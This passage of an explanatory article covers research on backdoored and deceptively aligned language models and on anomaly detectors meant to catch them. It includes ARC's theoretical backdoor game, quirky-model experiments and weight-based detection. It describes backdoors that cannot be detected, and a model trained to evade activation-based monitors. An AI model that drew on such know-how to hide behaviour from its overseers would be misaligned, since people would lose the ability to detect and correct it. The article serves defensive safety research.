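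Backdoors also resemble deceptive alignment, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) discusses in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. A backdoored model behaves like the original except on the trigger, much as a deceptive model behaves like an honest one until it concludes that training is over. The main difference is that an attacker plants a backdoor on purpose, whereas a deceptive model would come out of ordinary training, so ARC's analogy in effect treats the training process as the attacker.

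### The backdoor game

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by examining the model alone. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a defender who decides, when the model receives an input, whether that input is the trigger.

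They define the task as a game about functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1. Both functions in the game must belong to a known class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f.
2. The trigger x* is drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must disagree with f on x*, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
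4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender gets a complete description of one function, either f or f*, along with one input and the function's output on it. The defender also knows ε and can draw more inputs from D, labelled by the same function, but never sees the other function. The defender wins by accepting f or rejecting f*, so guessing wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

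Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, they could pick two functions that differ on a single input, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

It also matters that the attacker chooses f before learning the trigger. Suppose every function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an f that outputs 1 on it, then an f* that outputs 1 somewhere else. The backdoor would remove the unusual output on the trigger, so the defender would see an ordinary function and an ordinary input whether or not the function was backdoored.

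### How rare the difference must be

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends almost entirely on ε and the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of F. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label with every possible combination of 0s and 1s. For example, functions that output 1 when a number is above some cutoff and 0 otherwise have a VC dimension of 1. They can give any single number either label, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. According to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

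For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best winning probability any defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for dε times a factor that stays between two fixed constants as d grows. The defender can therefore be confident of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender fails when ε reaches 1/d because F can label some set of d inputs in every possible way. The attacker makes D uniform over these inputs, picks a random labelling as f, and then changes the label of x*. The new labelling differs from f on only 1/d of the inputs and was just as likely to be picked, so the defender cannot tell that a label was changed.

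When ε is much smaller, the defender can win by learning and voting:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) inputs and label them with the function received.
2. Use these labels to predict the label of the suspect input.
3. Repeat many times with fresh samples, and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if the vote disagrees with the function's own output.

Each set of samples has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which f and f* disagree. Most predictions are therefore based on labels that match f's, and they usually recover f's answer. If d is 100 and ε is one in a million, each round uses about 200,000 samples, and with enough rounds the defender is wrong at most about 0.15% of the time.

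This looks encouraging for detecting deceptive alignment. If a deceptive model differed from an honest one on much more than 1/d of the training inputs, training would probably have exposed and removed the difference. Any deception that survives training should therefore be rare enough for a defender to detect in principle.

But ARC doubts that the voting method would carry over to deceptive models. The method works because a randomly chosen trigger is unlikely to affect the samples, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to defect by careful reasoning. New models trained from scratch could also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first one.

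### Learning, defending and obfuscation

The voting method can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied defenders that run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n and 1/δ. They compared defense to PAC (probably approximately correct) learning. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm, given labelled examples from any distribution, produces with high probability a function that is nearly always right on that distribution.

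Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the efficient learning algorithm in the vote. The reverse is false, at least in an idealised setting where programs can query a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2^n functions whose outputs look random and unrelated. No efficient algorithm can learn the class, but any two of its functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted f* to choose.

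Defence is trivial in that example, but it is no longer trivial if each function may also contain one exception, an input for which it stores a separate answer. The attacker can plant a backdoor by adding an exception, which the defender can catch by checking whether the suspect input is the exception. The functions are still too random to learn.

The main negative result is about Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that can express essentially anything a neural network can. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can protect the class of polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour. If two circuits of the same size behave identically, no efficient test can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Cryptographers have constructed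 such obfuscators from well-studied assumptions.

In the proof, f is an obfuscated circuit that uses a secret key to compute a random-looking bit from each input. To make f*, the attacker "punctures" the key at x*. The punctured key still gives the right bit for every other input, but reveals nothing useful about the bit for x*. The attacker then stores the wrong bit for x* in the circuit and obfuscates the result.

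The two functions disagree on only one of the 2^n inputs, and an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than guessing. The obfuscation hides the fact that x* is an exception, and the correct output at x* can't be recovered from the punctured key.

A defender who had the original key could compute the correct bit for x* and see that f* outputs the opposite one. A record of training might help developers in the same way, which gives ARC another reason to want to watch training. ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but notes that trained networks are already obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still struggle to understand them.

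The comparison suggests a direction for research but doesn't provide a method, because the key gives the right answer directly and nobody has shown that a training record contains anything that does the same. ARC suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, or in which the attacker can use only a limited amount of computation.

### A defence that reads the mechanism

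For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a defence that requires no learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf k checks deep receives a fraction 2^(−k) of them. The defender follows the suspect input through the tree and rejects it if its leaf is too deep.

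Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^(−40), about one in a trillion. The trigger reaches one leaf in f and another in f*, and the trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. If the depths of these two leaves added up to less than 40, the trees would disagree on more than 2^(−40) of all inputs, which the rules forbid. So at least one of the leaves must be 20 or more checks deep. The chance that a random trigger reaches such a leaf in f is at most 1,000 × 2^(−20), or about 0.1%, so the deep leaf is almost always in f*.

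This defence takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its output on the given input, without running it on others. They think such defences are more likely to carry over to deceptive models than defences based on learning, but they have few examples.

Thomas Read found a case that shows how a simple mechanistic defence can fail. With three bits, let f be "x2 and x3" and let f* be

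(x1 or (x2 and x3)) and x2.

They disagree only on the input 110. Read's construction extends this pattern to n bits, where they disagree only on the input with n − 1 ones followed by a zero. That trigger is extremely rare when n is large, yet every gate in f* still receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight. A monitor that checked the gates one at a time would find nothing unusual about the trigger.

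Rewriting the longer formula with ordinary algebra exposes the backdoor, because part of the result is true only when the first n − 1 bits are all ones. Whether a monitor detects the backdoor therefore depends on how it divides up the computation. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible for shallow circuits, in which the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of n.

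### Stories, sensors and quirky models

Experiments on trained language models began before these theorems. In 2023 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering, the problem in the diamond example. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose describe it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* as a set of generated stories, each with a true outcome and a measurement that can be wrong. Detection methods learn from trusted cases, where the measurement is known to be right, and must then identify false measurements in other cases. Jenner considered most of the methods Redwood tried fairly simple and expected that better ones exist.

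Later that year, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, introduced models that answer questions in two ways. If the prompt mentions Alice, the model answers correctly as far as it can. If the prompt mentions Bob, it follows a fixed faulty rule. They wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and trained eight language models on each, which gave 96 quirky models. These are some of the rules:

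| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes, if its longitude is east of Greenwich |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes, if it is the region's largest city |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains a word from a list of positive words |

Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. For example, it correctly places Tokyo in the northern hemisphere, but only because Tokyo lies east of Greenwich. Such cases directly test mechanistic anomaly detection, because the output matches Alice's and only the mechanism differs.

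Mallen and colleagues also found that the models usually retain the right answer internally while giving Bob's. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise correct answers on Alice's easy questions. On Bob's hard questions, the best type of probe recovered 75% of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's. This supports the hope behind safe distillation that a model may still compute the trusted answer after it stops giving it.

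### Measuring distance from the usual

The standard detector fits a Gaussian to a model's activations on trusted inputs. For a new vector of activations x, it computes the Mahalanobis distance

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the trusted activations. The distance is large when x would be improbable under the Gaussian.

For example, suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1 on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.8. The squared distance of a point (a, b) is then

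(a² − 1.6ab + b²)/0.36.

At (2, 2) the distance is 2.1, and at (2, −2) it is 6.3. Each activation is two standard deviations from its mean in both cases, but the two usually rise and fall together, so a high value of one with a low value of the other is much more surprising.

The detector uses only means and covariances, so it misses the same dependences as covariance propagation. Suppose two activations behave like independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and a third is 1 exactly when the first two agree. The combination 000 then never occurs on trusted inputs, but its Mahalanobis distance is √3, the same as for each of the four combinations that do occur.

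Johnston and colleagues tested many alternatives. Some change the scoring rule. The local outlier factor, for instance, compares how crowded the trusted data are around the new point with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours, so it doesn't assume a Gaussian. Others replace the activations with different features:

- **Attribution:** estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one of its components had its average activation instead of its actual one.
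- **Probe shift:** train a probe to predict the model's answer from a middle layer, then estimate how much changes to earlier components would harm its predictions.
- **Sparse autoencoder features:** count the active features that were never active on trusted inputs.
- **Misconception probe:** train a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, and use its output as the score.
- **Rephrasing:** measure how much the answer changes when the prompt repeats the question and suggests that the answer might be no.

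Attribution comes closest to capturing the reason for a model's answer, because it gives little weight to a component that is unusually active but doesn't affect the answer.

### No detector worked everywhere

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

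Mallen and colleagues fitted a Mahalanobis detector to probe outputs on easy questions whose prompts contained the name Alice. They then tested whether it could distinguish hard questions with the name Bob from hard questions with the name Alice. With the best probes, its average AUROC was 0.95. But because every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without it.

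In April 2025, Johnston and colleagues made this shortcut harder to use by giving each character 16 names. The trusted data contained the easiest quarter of the questions and four Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter and twelve new names of each kind, so the detectors had to accept unfamiliar names and harder questions as normal. The change lowered scores on many tasks. These are average AUROCs for two quirky models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

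| Features and scoring rule | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder, count of new features | not tested | 0.737 |
| Misconception probe | 0.642 | not tested |
| Rephrasing | 0.506 | not tested |

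A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 can still miss most anomalies when few false alarms are allowed. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs would catch about 20% of anomalies. With an AUROC of 0.95 and the same false alarm rate, it would catch about half.

The averages also conceal large differences between tasks. These are the average scores of all the detectors on seven of the ten tasks:

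| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Review sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |

Scores were low on the hemisphere and science tasks partly because Llama didn't properly learn Bob's rule for either, which left little to detect. The science task was also flawed, because nearly all the trusted answers were "true" and nearly all the test answers were "false". But Llama did learn Bob's rules for populations and sentiment, and detection was still close to chance on both.

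On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.790 when they would differ. So it could often flag Bob's prompts even when the answer was right, which is impossible from the output alone. But it may have been detecting the model's representation of a Bob-like character rather than the use of a faulty rule. The experiment can't distinguish the two because the character always determines the rule.

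Detectors did best when Alice's and Bob's activations were far apart, and none did well when the two groups almost completely overlapped. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 with the local outlier factor scores and at 0.99 with the autoencoder count scores, so the three methods were mostly detecting the same differences. They measure whether a model's activations are unusual, which so far is only a rough guide to whether the reasons for its output are unusual.

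Attribution scores correlated less closely with the Mahalanobis scores (0.60) and sometimes detected anomalies that activations missed. When Mistral classified whether one sentence implied another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. On review sentiment, however, the same attribution detector scored only 0.432.

### Negative results from EleutherAI

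EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, had reported similar problems in an earlier update on Mistral. The Mahalanobis detector did best among methods that judge each input as it arrives, averaging 0.871. Adding attribution features to the activations lowered this to 0.850, and averaging the two sets of scores gave 0.843. The misconception probe and the rephrasing test also failed. High accuracy on some tasks depended on settings that might be hard to choose without examples of anomalies.

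Detection was easier when the researchers could collect a batch of unlabelled test inputs before judging any of them. One method, which looks for directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted data, raised the average to 0.936. Batch detection could help developers find a recurring fault, but it would come too late if the first anomaly were a catastrophe.

EleutherAI's plots also show the problem of harmless novelty. On the population task, one direction in Mistral's activations separated Alice from Bob, and another separated the easy trusted questions from harder but normal ones. A detector that measures distance from the trusted average responds to both differences.

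The group tried the same approach on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of about 0.8 on a standard classifier, but did no better than chance on one trained to resist such images.

### Comparing inputs by the weights they share

A newer approach avoids activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether an output depends on the same weights as outputs on trusted data. Their detector works like this:

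1. Make many slightly different copies of the model by randomly changing its weights, while staying close to the originals.
2. Measure each copy's loss on every trusted input. For the new input, measure how far the copy departs from the original model's answer.
3. Calculate how strongly the new input's losses correlate with those of each trusted input across the copies.
4. Average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

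If an image classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings, a change that damages its wing detector will raise the loss on many aeroplane pictures at once. A picture that the model classifies as an aeroplane because of a planted trigger depends on different weights, so its loss will change independently of the loss on those pictures.

Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. Another was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. A third model had extra training to make its backdoor hard to find in its activations. The AUROCs were:

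| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best of four activation detectors | Weight-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade detection | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Detectors that read activations can fail on inputs optimized to evade them. The weight-based detector scored perfectly on the third model, but that model was trained against activation detectors, so the score doesn't establish that the weight-based detector is immune to attack.

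The method also takes far more computation than computing a Mahalanobis distance, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a cheaper detector has flagged. It needs trusted examples in which both the mechanism and the output are known to be normal, though they report that its performance declines only gradually if up to 5% of the examples contain the trigger.

The results on image classifiers were less decisive. Keenan and colleagues rated each defence on how well it blocked the backdoor and preserved accuracy, with 0.5 for a defence that does nothing. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, their best detector for single inputs averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. When only 0.1% did, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. They set each detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which a developer without labelled anomalies could not do.

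Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must mostly use weights that barely affect ordinary performance, since it would otherwise cause visible errors. Other evidence suggests that the mechanism can overlap more with ordinary processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that, in models with triggers that make them switch language, some components that process the triggers also process ordinary French and German. A backdoor that reuses ordinary components may produce few unusual activations to find. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes triggers as still difficult to detect when they vary or depend on a feature of the input instead of a fixed phrase.

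Comparing weights comes closer to comparing the reasons for a model's outputs, but it shows only that the model is processing an input differently, not whether the difference matters. When Keenan and colleagues gave a classifier of animals and vehicles harmless photographs of house numbers, the photographs formed their own clusters, far from both the normal images and the backdoored ones.

Backdoors may also be easier to detect than deception. Jenner notes that developers explicitly train a backdoored model to misbehave, while a deceptive model would first misbehave after release. In the fixed-tag experiment, the Mahalanobis detector's score rose from 0.779 after 1,024 training examples to 0.943 after 4,096, as the backdoor became more established.
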